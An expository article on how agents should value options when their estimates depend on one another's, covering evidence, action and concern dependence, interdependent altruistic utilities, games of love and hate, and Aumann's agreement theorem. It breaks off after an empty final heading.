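# Assigning expected values when agents' estimates depend on each other's estimates

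## Three ways one valuation can depend on another

Decision theory usually starts with a single agent who calculates an option's expected value by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. The calculation is harder when it depends on another agent's expected value. An oil company may treat a rival's bid as evidence of how much oil a field holds. A charity may want to build a clinic only if a second charity will staff it, and a parent may value a holiday largely by how much the children will enjoy it. Often the second agent's estimate also depends on the first's. Economists and game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, but not all of their methods apply to every case.

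### The terms

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A project that returns 30 with probability one third, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. An agent's valuation of an option is its expected value to that agent. An estimate is an agent's expected value for any uncertain quantity, given what the agent knows. A conditional expectation is an expected value recalculated using new information. For example, a roll of a fair die has an expected value of 3.5, but a player who learns that the result is even should expect 4.

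A fixed point is an input that a rule leaves unchanged. The rule "halve the number and add 3" turns 10 into 8 but leaves 6 as 6, so 6 is a fixed point. For several agents, a fixed point is a set of valuations that stays the same when each agent recalculates from the others' valuations. A Nash equilibrium applies the same idea to actions. Each agent's action is the best available, given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the right, each driver does best to drive on the right, so everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

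Two further terms concern what agents believe about each other. Agents have a common prior when they start from the same probability distribution and their beliefs differ only because of private information. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that every card in a shuffled pack is equally likely to be drawn. Ann glimpses that the drawn card is red, so she gives the king of hearts a probability of 1/26. Ben glimpses that it is a jack, queen or king, so he gives it 1/12. Common knowledge requires more than both people knowing a fact. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines it for two people as a fact that both know, that each knows the other knows, that each knows the other knows they know, and so on without end. Its example is an event at which both are present and see each other. If each had read about the event alone at home, both would know of it, but neither would know that the other did.

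### One project, two funders

Ann and Ben are valuing the same project. Based on her own study, Ann estimates that it is worth 10 to her. Ben's valuation also starts at 10, but then rises to 14. How far Ann should change her valuation depends on why his matters to her. In each of the three cases below, it matters for only one reason. A is Ann's valuation and B is Ben's.

Suppose first that Ben's number is evidence. The project is worth the same to both of them, Ben has studied it separately, and he has no money to put in. Neither had much to go on beforehand, and Ben's mistakes have nothing to do with Ann's. Ann should then average the two numbers, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error:

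A = w × 10 + (1 − w) × B

Here w is Ann's share of the total precision. If the two studies are equally precise, w is one half and Ann's valuation rises from 10 to 12. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) apply the same rule to traders predicting what an asset will pay, so a trader gives equal weight to two equally precise signals.

Aumann's coin is a smaller example. Two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private; one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Aumann proved more generally that people with a common prior cannot have different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge. In the coin example, each can infer the other's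 result only because each knows that the other tossed once. Three heads and a tail would also have produced 2/3, so a listener who doesn't know the number of tosses can't tell how much evidence the estimate is based on, or how far to move.

Now suppose Ben's valuation matters to Ann because it affects whether he funds the project. The project pays her 10 if Ben also funds it and nothing otherwise. She already has all his evidence, and his valuation rose because the site turned out to be close to his office, which is convenient only for him. Ben can afford only one project, and his next-best choice is worth 12 to him.

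A = 10 × P(Ben funds, given B)

When B is 10, Ben puts his money elsewhere and the project is worth nothing to Ann. If B rises to 14, he funds it and her valuation jumps from 0 to 10. A further rise to 18 would not change her valuation, because Ben would already fund the project at 14. If Ann is unsure where Ben's cut-off lies, her valuation rises gradually with B instead of jumping, but only as far as the rise in B changes the chance that he funds the project.

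In the last version, Ann can pay for the project by herself, and Ben only benefits from it. Ann cares how well Ben does. Her personal payoff, which is what the project gives her before she counts any concern for others, is 10. Her concern weight, a, is how much one unit of Ben's valuation adds to hers.

A = 10 + a × B

With a concern weight of one quarter, Ann's valuation rises from 12.5 to 13.5, even though she has learned nothing about what the project will do for her and Ben has done nothing. If Ann envied Ben, the weight would be negative, and the same good news for him would lower her valuation. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied groups in which everyone's utility depends in this way on everyone else's, and asked when such a system determines each person's preferences.

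So a change of 4 in Ben's number moves Ann's by 2, 10 or 1, depending on which of the three ways applies. Someone who used the concern formula when Ben's number was evidence would get a wrong answer even with accurate inputs.

Economists often classify these dependences differently. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) sorts interactions by whether one agent's action changes another's constraints, expectations or preferences. Expectations interactions are dependence through evidence. Preference interactions are mostly dependence through action, since they include the standard set-up of game theory, in which each player's utility depends on what the others choose. Constraint interactions, such as a road that gets slower as more people drive on it, are also dependence through action. Manski's initial scheme leaves out concern, but he adds it as part of a more general class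 and remarks that depending on another agent's preferences differs from depending on their actions.

### Telling the kinds apart

We can tell the pure cases apart by asking whether Ann's estimate would still change with Ben's if she already had all his evidence, and whether it would still change if Ben could not act.

| Why Ben's number matters | Ann's change when Ben goes from 10 to 14 | Moves if Ann has all Ben's evidence? | Moves if Ben cannot act? |
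|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +2 | No | Yes |
| Action | +10 | Yes | No |
| Concern | +1 | Yes | Yes |

Real cases often mix these kinds of dependence, and their effects do not simply add up. Suppose Ben's valuation is evidence about the project and also determines whether he funds it. If his valuation rises from 10 to 14, Ann's rises from 0 to 12, with 10 of the increase because the project will happen and 2 because it looks better than she thought. A rise from 6 to 10 in Ben's valuation is equally good news about the project, but Ann's valuation stays at 0 because Ben still doesn't fund it.

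It is hard to tell which mixture is present just by watching what people do. Manski argues that many different interaction processes could produce the same observed outcomes, as could people acting in isolation. He recommends running well-designed experiments and asking people how they see their interactions.

In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) describe a field experiment on a question close to Ann's second. A Brazilian brokerage telephoned 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives and offered them a new investment. The minimum purchase was about half the median client's monthly income, so the stakes were serious. The broker called one member of each pair first. If that client chose to buy, a lottery with even odds decided whether the purchase went through. The broker then called the other member. Some of these second clients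 heard nothing about the first client's decision. Others heard that the first client had wanted to buy and had either lost or won the lottery.

Among the second clients whose friend had chosen to buy the asset, 42% of the 26 who heard nothing about that choice bought it too. The share was 71% among the 24 who learned that their friend had tried to buy it and failed, and 93% among the 28 who learned that their friend now owned it. The increase from 42% to 71% is the effect of evidence alone, because the friend's choice revealed a good opinion of the asset but the friend did not have it. The further increase to 93% is the effect of the friend's ownership.

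The groups are small, and both steps are only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, so their sizes are rough estimates. The second step also started from 71%, so it could not have exceeded 29 points. Bursztyn and colleagues give two reasons why a friend's ownership might matter. Friends can follow an investment together, which is dependence through action, and people dislike falling behind their friends, which is closer to concern, though of a competitive kind. The lottery separates evidence well from action and concern, but it doesn't separate those two from each other.

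### The regress and the fixed point

So far only Ann has been reacting. Suppose Ben also cares about Ann, with the same personal payoff of 10 and the same concern weight of one quarter. Each valuation is now 10 plus a quarter of the other, so calculating Ann's requires Ben's, which requires Ann's again, and so on without end. This is the regress. Ann can follow it step by step, and her valuation goes 10, 12.5, 13.125, 13.28 and so on, in smaller and smaller steps. Or she can look for a pair of valuations that are consistent with each other. If both are 13⅓, each equals 10 plus a quarter of the other, and recalculating changes nothing. The regress converges to this fixed point, so the two describe the same problem.

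The two descriptions do not always fit together this well. If the project pays Ann and Ben only when both fund it, "both fund" and "neither funds" are both fixed points. The steps in the chain (I will if you will, you will if I will, and so on) don't shrink, so they don't lead Ann to either one. Evidence raises a different problem. Suppose Ann's study gives 10 and Ben's gives 14, with equal precision, so the right estimate for both is 12. If each keeps averaging their own study with the other's latest number, they settle at 11⅓ and 12⅔. This is a fixed point of their rule, but it is wrong because Ben's latest number already includes Ann's study, and she counts it again as if it were his.

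Keynes gave the best-known image of the regress in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), while explaining why professional investors pay so little attention to what a company will earn over its life. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 in three months. He compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor tries to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", rather than picking the faces that she or most people really find prettiest. Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

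Keynes did not ask whether the degrees ever end, but the economist Oskar Morgenstern had done so a year earlier, using the example of Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can leave his train at Dover or at an earlier stop, and Moriarty wants to be waiting wherever he gets off. Moriarty can foresee whatever Holmes plans, but Holmes can foresee that and change his plan. In the passage quoted in *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), Morgenstern describes "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". He argues that only an arbitrary decision can break the chain, not knowledge, and that the other side would have to foresee that decision too. He thought that involving more than two people would make the problem worse, and concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

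This conclusion is too strong. If a decision is part of a fixed point, the other side can foresee it without giving anyone a reason to change course. For example, a driver who foresees that everyone will keep to the right also keeps to the right. Morgenstern had found a case where no pair of definite choices is a fixed point, because whichever stations the two men pick, one of them would rather have picked the other station. He was not the only one to worry about foresight. Hayek noted in *Economics and Knowledge* that recent attempts in several fields to get beyond traditional equilibrium analysis had all soon come to center on the question of foresight.

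Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the same chain for game theory's slow progress on games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation, on what it expects the second firm to expect about the first firm's payoffs, a second-order expectation, and so on. In a game with ten players, each has to form 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

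Harsanyi replaced the whole sequence with one probability distribution over everything the players might privately know. Each player's beliefs at every level follow from that distribution, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* explains. In the main version of his theory, all the players start from the same distribution, so it is a common prior. Aumann relied on the same assumption, but admitted that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily about probabilities. He did not think this disproved the assumption, since each of them may suspect the other of reasoning badly from the evidence.

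## Solving the valuations of agents who care about each other

When valuations depend on each other only through concern, ordinary algebra is enough to find a consistent set, as long as the agents don't care about each other too strongly. Suppose a project gives Ann a personal payoff of 10 and Ben one of 4, and each has a concern weight of one half:

A = 10 + ½ × B

B = 4 + ½ × A

### Round by round

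Ann can start with the personal payoffs, 10 and 4, and recalculate both valuations from them. Hers becomes 10 + 2 = 12 and Ben's becomes 4 + 5 = 9. Recalculating from 12 and 9 gives 14.5 and 10, and the next two rounds give 15 and 11.25, then 15.625 and 11.5. The valuations converge to 16 and 12, which are consistent because 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

In the first round, Ann adds 2 to her valuation because Ben gets a payoff of 4. In the second, she adds 2.5 because Ben added 5 in the first round for her payoff of 10. Her next two additions are 0.5 and 0.625. An effect takes two rounds to travel from one person to the other and back, which multiplies it by both concern weights. Both weights are 0.5 here, so each effect shrinks to a quarter of its size every two rounds, and the total stays finite.

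Substitution is quicker. If Ann replaces B in her own equation with 4 + ½ × A, she gets A = 12 + ¼ × A, so A is 16. The same steps work for any payoffs, with a as Ann's concern weight and b as Ben's:

A = (Ann's payoff + a × Ben's payoff) / (1 − ab)

B = (Ben's payoff + b × Ann's payoff) / (1 − ab)

For larger groups it is easier to write all the equations as one:

v = u + Wv

Here u is the list of personal payoffs, v is the list of valuations, and W is a table of concern weights, with one row for each agent. Replacing the v on the right with the whole right-hand side, again and again, gives the layers from before: v = u + Wu + W²u + W³u and so on. The direct solution is v = (I − W)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and the raised −1 stands for the inverse, the matrix that undoes I − W. For Ann and Ben the inverse is:

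| | Per unit of Ann's payoff | Per unit of Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's valuation | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Ben's valuation | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Ann's valuation is 4/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4, which is 16 again. Each entry is the effect of one more unit of payoff on a valuation, including all the feedback between the agents' valuations.

### When the rounds run away

Now suppose Ann's concern weight is 1.5 and Ben's is 1, with the same payoffs. Solving the equations gives −32 for Ann and −28 for Ben. Both equations hold, because 10 + 1.5 × (−28) is −32 and 4 + (−32) is −28. But the project benefits both of them and neither wishes the other harm, so it makes no sense for both to value it below zero.

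| | Ann, weights ½ and ½ | Ben | Ann, weights 1.5 and 1 | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Round 1 | 12 | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| Round 2 | 14.5 | 10 | 31 | 20 |
| Round 3 | 15 | 11.25 | 40 | 35 |
| Round 4 | 15.625 | 11.5 | 62.5 | 44 |
| Fixed point | 16 | 12 | −32 | −28 |

The negative pair is a fixed point, but the regress moves away from it. Ann's valuation starts 42 above −32. It is 63 above after two rounds and 94.5 above after four, so the gap grows by half every two rounds. With weights of one half, her distance from 16 falls from 6 to 1.5 to 0.375 over the same rounds. Similarly, the formula 1/(1 − r) gives the sum 1 + r + r² + … only when r lies between −1 and 1. At r = 1.5 it gives −2, although every term is positive and the sum grows without limit.

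The economist David Pearce gave a similar example in 1983, with concern weights of 2. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote his explanation of why the algebraic solution can't be right. If one person's payoff falls by 1, her valuation should first fall by 1, then the other's should fall by 2, and then hers by a further 4. But in the algebraic solution, both valuations rise. Pearce suggested calling this instability. If Ann's and Ben's weights are 1.5 and 1, their equations don't give the project a usable value, so −32 should not be used in any decision.

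### How much concern is too much

For two agents, the rounds settle if the product ab lies between −1 and 1. An individual weight can be larger than 1. If Ann's weight is 3 and Ben's is 0.2, their product is 0.6 and the valuations settle at 55 and 15. Weights can also be negative. If Ann's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is −0.5, meaning that he envies her, the project is worth 9.6 to her and −0.8 to him. Ann values it at less than her personal payoff because she cares about Ben, and his envy makes the project bad for him.

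With more than two agents, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose three friends each get a payoff of 10 and each has a concern weight of 0.6 for each of the other two. The product of any pair's weights is only 0.36, but each friend's total concern is 1.2, and the valuations climb from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising. Solving the equations directly gives −50 for everyone. With weights of 0.4 instead, the total is 0.8 and the valuations settle at 50.

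The exact condition is that the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales certain lists of numbers without changing their proportions. The spectral radius is the square root of ab for two agents with positive weights, and 1.2 or 0.8 for the three friends.

A simpler test is whether I − W has a dominant diagonal, meaning that the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the sizes of the other entries combined. The diagonal entries are all 1, and the others are the agents' concern weights with their signs reversed, so the test requires the sizes of each agent's weights to add up to less than 1. Passing guarantees that the rounds settle, but some systems that settle fail the test, such as the one where Ann's weight is 3. A looser version allows a change of units first. If Ann records her valuations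 in units four times as large, the weights become 0.75 and 0.8, and both rows pass. When no weight is negative, a suitable change of units exists exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.

Bergstrom used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to determine when a system of interdependent utilities gives each person a single utility for every allocation (a complete list of who consumes what). He identified which changes to a system leave everyone's ranking of allocations the same. He also extended the theory to infinitely many people, which is necessary to cover all future generations.

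### Getting the weights from people

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, approach the same equations as decision analysts, who help people work out what they want before they choose. Their condition for solving the system is weaker than Bergstrom's. In the additive two-person case it only requires that ab is not exactly 1, so the weights of 1.5 and 1 would pass. Simon and colleagues argue that an analyst is unlikely to end up with such weights anyway, because analysts normally scale a person's weights to add up to 1. Whatever share Ann gives to Ben's valuation, the rest goes to her own payoff:

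A = α × (Ann's payoff) + (1 − α) × B

If Ann and Ben each split their weight equally between their own payoff and the other's valuation, payoffs of 10 and 4 give valuations of 8 and 6. These are half of the earlier 16 and 12 because each person's own payoff now counts for half as much. As long as no weight is negative and everyone gives some weight to their own payoff, the total concern in each row is below 1 and the rounds converge.

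This scaling cannot describe two people who each put the other's personal payoff above their own, because that requires a product above 1. Even strong concern for each other does not make two people agree completely. If each gives nine tenths of the weight to the other, payoffs of 10 and 4 lead to valuations of about 7.16 and 6.84. Simon and colleagues note that the two valuations can be equal only when the personal payoffs are equal, so even devoted couples can rank two options differently.

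Ann and Ben also need to agree on how Ben's outcomes compare. If Ann thinks Ben would gain as much from moving from a small room to a medium one as from a medium one to a large one, Ben has to think so too. Simon and colleagues call this midvalue consistency. Without it, the payoffs Ann cares about on Ben's behalf may not match his own.

A group of ten has 90 separate concern weights, which is a lot to ask about. For people who belong to a common group, Simon and colleagues suggest treating the group as an extra agent. Each member cares about how well the group does, and the group's success depends partly on how well each member does, so ten members need only 20 weights. Their example is a team of volunteers choosing its next activity, who want to advance their cause but also need to stay happy and motivated. The method only works if members care about the group as a whole and have no special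 concern for particular people in it.

### Should Ann care about Ben's valuation or only his payoff?

In 2009 the decision analysts David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued that altruistic preferences should include only other people's personal payoffs, which prevents the regress. In their example, a couple has a meal. If she enjoys it, he is happier, which makes her happier, which makes him happier again. Bell and Keeney objected that this counts the same enjoyment more than once. Under their rule, Ann's valuation is 10 + ½ × 4 = 12 and Ben's is 4 + ½ × 10 = 9.

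*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses the same rule for any number of people. Each person has a personal utility and tries to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's personal utilities. In one example, a mother gives a weight of one half to her partner and to each of her children, and one ten-thousandth to everyone else, which is just enough for her to give up her life for 10,000 strangers.

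Simon and colleagues accept that double counting is a legitimate concern, but point out that solving for the fixed point makes the endless calculation unnecessary. They also think that counting Ben's whole valuation better fits the idea of caring about him without being paternalistic. If Ben most wants his sister to get well, and Ann counts only his personal payoff, she ignores what matters most to him.

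The fixed point deals with the endless calculation, but whether Ann should count Ben's pleasure in her own success still depends on what she cares about. For two people whose weights stay the same, the answer doesn't affect any choice when ab is below 1. Counting such pleasure multiplies the value of every option by 1/(1 − ab), which is positive, so both rules rank the options in the same order. Here the factor is 4/3, which raises Ann's value from 12 to 16 and Ben's from 9 to 12. Suppose a second project would pay Ann 8 and Ben 10. Ann values it at 13 under Bell and Keeney's rule and at 17⅓ under the other, so she prefers it to the first project under both. The same goes for gambles, because multiplying every payoff by a positive number doesn't change which gamble has the higher expected value.

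If ab is above 1, the factor is negative, so the two rules rank options in opposite orders. With weights of 1.5 and 1, for example, the factor is −2. Bell and Keeney's rule gives Ann a sensible valuation of 16, but the algebra for whole valuations turns this into −32. An agent who acted on the negative valuations would pick the worst option.

The rules also differ when the weights can change. If Ben's weight on Ann rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her valuation rises from 16 to 20 when she counts his whole valuation, but stays at 12 when she counts only his payoff. The difference matters if Ann is deciding whether to become closer to Ben. It also matters for group decisions, because adding up valuations that already include concern for others can make a shared purchase look better than its personal benefits justify. Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) introduces this problem with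 a couple choosing an apartment.

Adding a third person can change the ranking even with fixed weights. Suppose Ann puts a weight of one half on Ben, Ben puts a weight of one half on Cat, and Ann has no direct concern for Cat. A project would lower Ann's personal payoff by 1, raise Cat's by 10 and leave Ben's unchanged. If Ann counts only Ben's personal payoff, the project is worth −1 to her and she rejects it. If she counts his whole valuation, the project is worth 5 to Ben, which adds 2.5 to its value for Ann. Its total value to her is then 1.5, so she accepts it.

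Ann could reach the same decision under Bell and Keeney's rule by giving Cat's payoff a weight of one quarter. Any system of whole valuations that settles can be rewritten this way, with the entries of the inverse matrix as the new weights. The reverse is sometimes possible. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill’s Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, studied people who care both about what others want and about what is objectively in their interests. As Ray and Vohra explain, one step in his proof starts with utilities that are weighted sums of everyone's interests and, under certain conditions, rewrites them so that each person cares about the others' whole utilities. An analyst can therefore use either form, but must know which one a person had in mind when stating the weights.

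### Chains of generations

Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, assume that each generation cares about its descendants' overall well-being, including their concern for their own descendants. If each generation cares directly only about the next, with a weight of one half, a grandmother counts her son's payoff at one half of her own, her granddaughter's at one quarter, and so on, which is ordinary exponential discounting. If each generation instead cares directly about all its descendants, the grandmother might put a weight of 1/4 on her son's valuation, 1/8 on her granddaughter's, 1/16 on the next, and so on. These weights add up to one half, so the infinite sum still converges. Once the indirect effects are included, her son's payoff counts for 1/4 and her granddaughter's for 3/16, and from then on each generation counts for three quarters as much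 as the one before.

The weights drop sharply only at the first step, from 1 to 1/4. If her son can give something up for his daughter, the grandmother wants him to do it whenever his daughter would gain more than 4/3 of what he loses. If he has the same kind of preferences, he will do it only when his daughter would gain more than four times what he loses, and the grandmother would do the same in his place. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and often treat the resulting disagreement between earlier and later plans as irrational. Galperti and Strulovici show that it follows from caring directly about more than one future generation, which they think weakens the case for paternalistic interventions. The pattern of weights depends on concern being linear. In their more general model, the weight on one generation's consumption can depend on how much the others consume.

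### Games of love and hate

So far the payoffs have been fixed, but they often depend on what people choose to do. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide how to spend an evening, and each choice directly affects only the payoff of the person who makes it. Ann's own payoff is then the only part of the formula for her valuation that she controls, so she should make it as large as possible. If Ben cares about her, he would want her to do this too.

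Even two people who envy each other can't both do better than this if the envy is mild. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a concern weight of minus one half and consider spoiling both evenings. Each gains only if the other gives up more than twice as much, which can't be true of both.

Ray and Vohra prove a much more general version of this result. In their games of love and hate, each person's payoff depends on their own action and on other people's payoffs. Any mixture of love and hate is allowed, and the dependence need not be linear. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Equilibria in most games don't have this property.

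The theorem requires the system to be coherent, which means that each set of actions leads to exactly one set of valuations and that the valuations can't grow without limit as they did with weights of 1.5 and 1. Every smaller group must also be coherent when the valuations of everyone outside it stay fixed. Finally, small changes in one person's valuation must not cause sudden jumps in another's.

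An example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom shows what can go wrong otherwise. Hatfield and McCoy both enjoy whiskey but hate each other, each with a concern weight of −2 for the other. Each can drink up to one unit. The product of the weights is 4, so the rounds don't settle, and the algebra gives each man a valuation of minus one third of his own whiskey plus two thirds of the other's. Under these valuations, each man does best by drinking nothing, which leaves both with a valuation of 0, although both would have a valuation of one third if each drank a full unit.

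The restriction to payoffs matters even more. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. A player suffers directly from the other's betrayal, whether or not the other benefits from it. Ray and Vohra show that this game can still be written as if each player's payoff depended on the other's payoff, but only by giving up coherence or continuity. The same is true of the project that pays Ann and Ben only if both fund it, where "neither funds" is an equilibrium that leaves both worse off. So the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria when payoffs depend directly on other players' actions. Ray and Vohra don't claim that games of love and hate are common.

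It also doesn't cover people dividing a fixed supply. In Bergstrom's 1989 pair of puzzles, *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. When everyone's concern is positive, a game of love and hate has one outcome that is best for everybody. Romeo and Juliet may have no such outcome, because the more spaghetti he eats, the less is left for her.

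### Concern without adding numbers

All of this assumes that Ben's valuation is a meaningful quantity that Ann can multiply by a weight. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object that people's choices may reveal only how they rank the options. Suppose Ann would get 5 from a first option and 3 from a second, while Ben's numbers are 4 and 9. With a concern weight of one half, Ann prefers the second option, by 7.5 to 7. But if only Ben's ranking matters, the square roots of his numbers, 2 and 3, describe his preferences just as well. Ann then prefers the first option, by 6 to 4.5.

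The objection is strongest when we only know how Ben ranks outcomes that are certain. If we also know how he chooses between gambles, and he maximises expected value, we can measure the gaps between his valuations, so we can no longer replace the valuations with their square roots. We can still change the unit, but Ann can adjust her concern weight to compensate. The additive method is therefore better justified for expected values than for simple rankings, although Ann still has to judge how much a unit of Ben's valuation is worth to her.

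Dziewulski and Woźny replace the weight with a rule that turns any ranking Ben might have into a ranking for Ann. One such rule gives each of three options three points for first place, two for second and one for third, then adds the points from Ann's own ranking and Ben's. If she ranks the options x, y, z and he ranks them y, z, x, then y wins with five points out of a possible six. They call one person more altruistic than another if Ben would prefer the first person's choices whatever his preferences are. They call a person altruistic if she never goes against a preference that she and Ben share.

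This avoids the problem of units but doesn't yet offer another way to solve the regress. Dziewulski and Woźny study a parent who responds to a child's fixed preferences, and they leave the case where parent and child respond to each other for future research.

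## Updating on estimates that others announce

When Ben's estimate is evidence, Ann risks counting her own study twice if she keeps averaging her estimate with his latest one. She should instead work out what he must have seen to arrive at his number. When he hears her new estimate, he can do the same.

### Why people cannot agree to disagree

Suppose there are nine equally likely states of the world, and a project pays 12 in states 3 and 4 and nothing in the others. Ann learns only which of three groups contains the true state: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Ben's groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Each knows the other's groups. If the true state is 1, Ann knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so she estimates the project's value at 4. Ben knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he estimates it at 6.

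Ann and Ben have a common prior, so by Aumann's theorem their estimates would be equal if both were common knowledge. Aumann stated the theorem for probabilities, but his argument also works for expected values. Whatever is common knowledge corresponds to a set of states that consists of whole groups of Ann's and also of whole groups of Ben's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 4, her estimate is 4 in each of her groups in that set, so the average payoff over the set is 4. If it is common knowledge that Ben's estimate is 6, the same reasoning gives an average of 6. The set can't have two different averages, so at least one of these estimates is not common knowledge.

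In the example, the groups overlap so that the only set of states that splits none of them is the full set of nine. The average payoff over all nine is 2⅔. Ann's possible estimates of 4, 4 and 0 also average 2⅔, and so do Ben's 6, 0 and 0 when weighted by the sizes of his groups. But neither person has the same estimate in every group, so neither estimate is common knowledge and the two estimates can differ.

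Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree if those estimates aren't common knowledge. A smaller example, adapted from Aumann's, has four equally likely states, with a payoff of 12 in states 1 and 4 and 0 in the others. Ann's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In state 1, Ann's estimate is 6 and Ben's is 4, and each can work out the other's estimate. But Ben thinks the state might be 3, where Ann wouldn't know whether his estimate was 4 or 12, so his estimate isn't common knowledge.

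The disagreement ends if they tell each other their estimates. When Ben says "4", he rules out state 4. In state 3, Ann would then know that the project pays nothing and would say "0". So if she says "6", Ben learns that the state is not 3 and raises his estimate to 6.

### Announce, update, announce again

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) turned this kind of conversation into a general procedure. Ann announces her estimate. Ben rules out every state in which she would have announced something else, recalculates, and announces his own estimate. Ann then does the same, and they continue in turn. If the number of groups is finite, the announcements stop ruling out states after a finite number of steps. Both estimates are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

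In state 1 of the nine-state example, the announcements are, in order, 4, 6, 4 and 4. The last column lists the states that are still possible for someone who has heard only the announcements.

| Announcement | Rules out | Why | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 4 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 6 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 4 | 4 | She would have said 12 | 1 to 3 |
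| Ben: 4 | None | | 1 to 3 |

Ann says "4" twice, but Ben learns something different each time. Her first announcement doesn't change his estimate, because he already knew that the state was not 7, 8 or 9. But it does affect what she learns from his reply. If the state were 5 or 6, he would now know that the project pays nothing, so he rules those states out by saying "6". If the state were 4, Ann would then know it and say "12". She says "4" again, so Ben rules out state 4 and his estimate falls to 4.

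Only Ben changes his estimate. If they had averaged their estimates, they would have settled on 5, which is wrong given their combined information.

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson points out how much this differs from ordinary argument. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's position would be pleased if Bob moved to 15%. According to Aaronson, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, although it might be 85% or 95%.

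This is true on average across all the situations in which Alice would say "90%", but not necessarily in each one, as Aaronson's version implies. In state 1, Ann says "4" and knows that Ben will reply "6". But his replies average 4 across the six states in which she would first say "4", because he would say "6" in four of them and "0" in the other two.

### Many rounds with no visible change

Estimates can also stay the same for a long time and then suddenly change. Suppose we add four states to the four-state example, all eight are equally likely, and the project pays 12 in states 1, 4, 7 and 8. Ann's groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. The true state is again 1.

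| Announcement | Rules out | What the speaker would have said there |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 6 | None | |
| Ben: 4 | 7, 8 | 12 |
| Ann: 6 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Ben: 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Ann: 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben: 6 | None | |

Every repetition after Ann's first announcement rules something out, because the speaker would have changed their estimate if the state had been one of those in the middle column. A listener might miss this and think that Ann and Ben were ignoring each other until Ben changed his estimate. With more layers of states, they would repeat their estimates for longer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree at step n.

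A well-known puzzle works the same way. In the version in Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a hundred children all have muddy foreheads, and each can see every forehead except their own. The teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks any child who knows that their own is muddy to stand. If only one child were muddy, that child would see no other mud and stand the first time. If two were muddy, each would see the other stay seated the first time and would stand the second time. With a hundred, nobody stands the first 99 times, and then they all stand. Every child could see mud before the teacher spoke, but the announcement made it common knowledge that at least one forehead was muddy.

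Two people who announce the same estimate may still go on to change it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct a conversation in which both speakers say "1/4" twice and then both move to 3/4. They also prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two rational people, as long as nobody disagrees with a speaker who has just claimed to be certain. A transcript alone therefore can't show whether two people are learning from each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find this comforting in a time of polarised debate, but it also makes the theory hard to test by listening to conversations.

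### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

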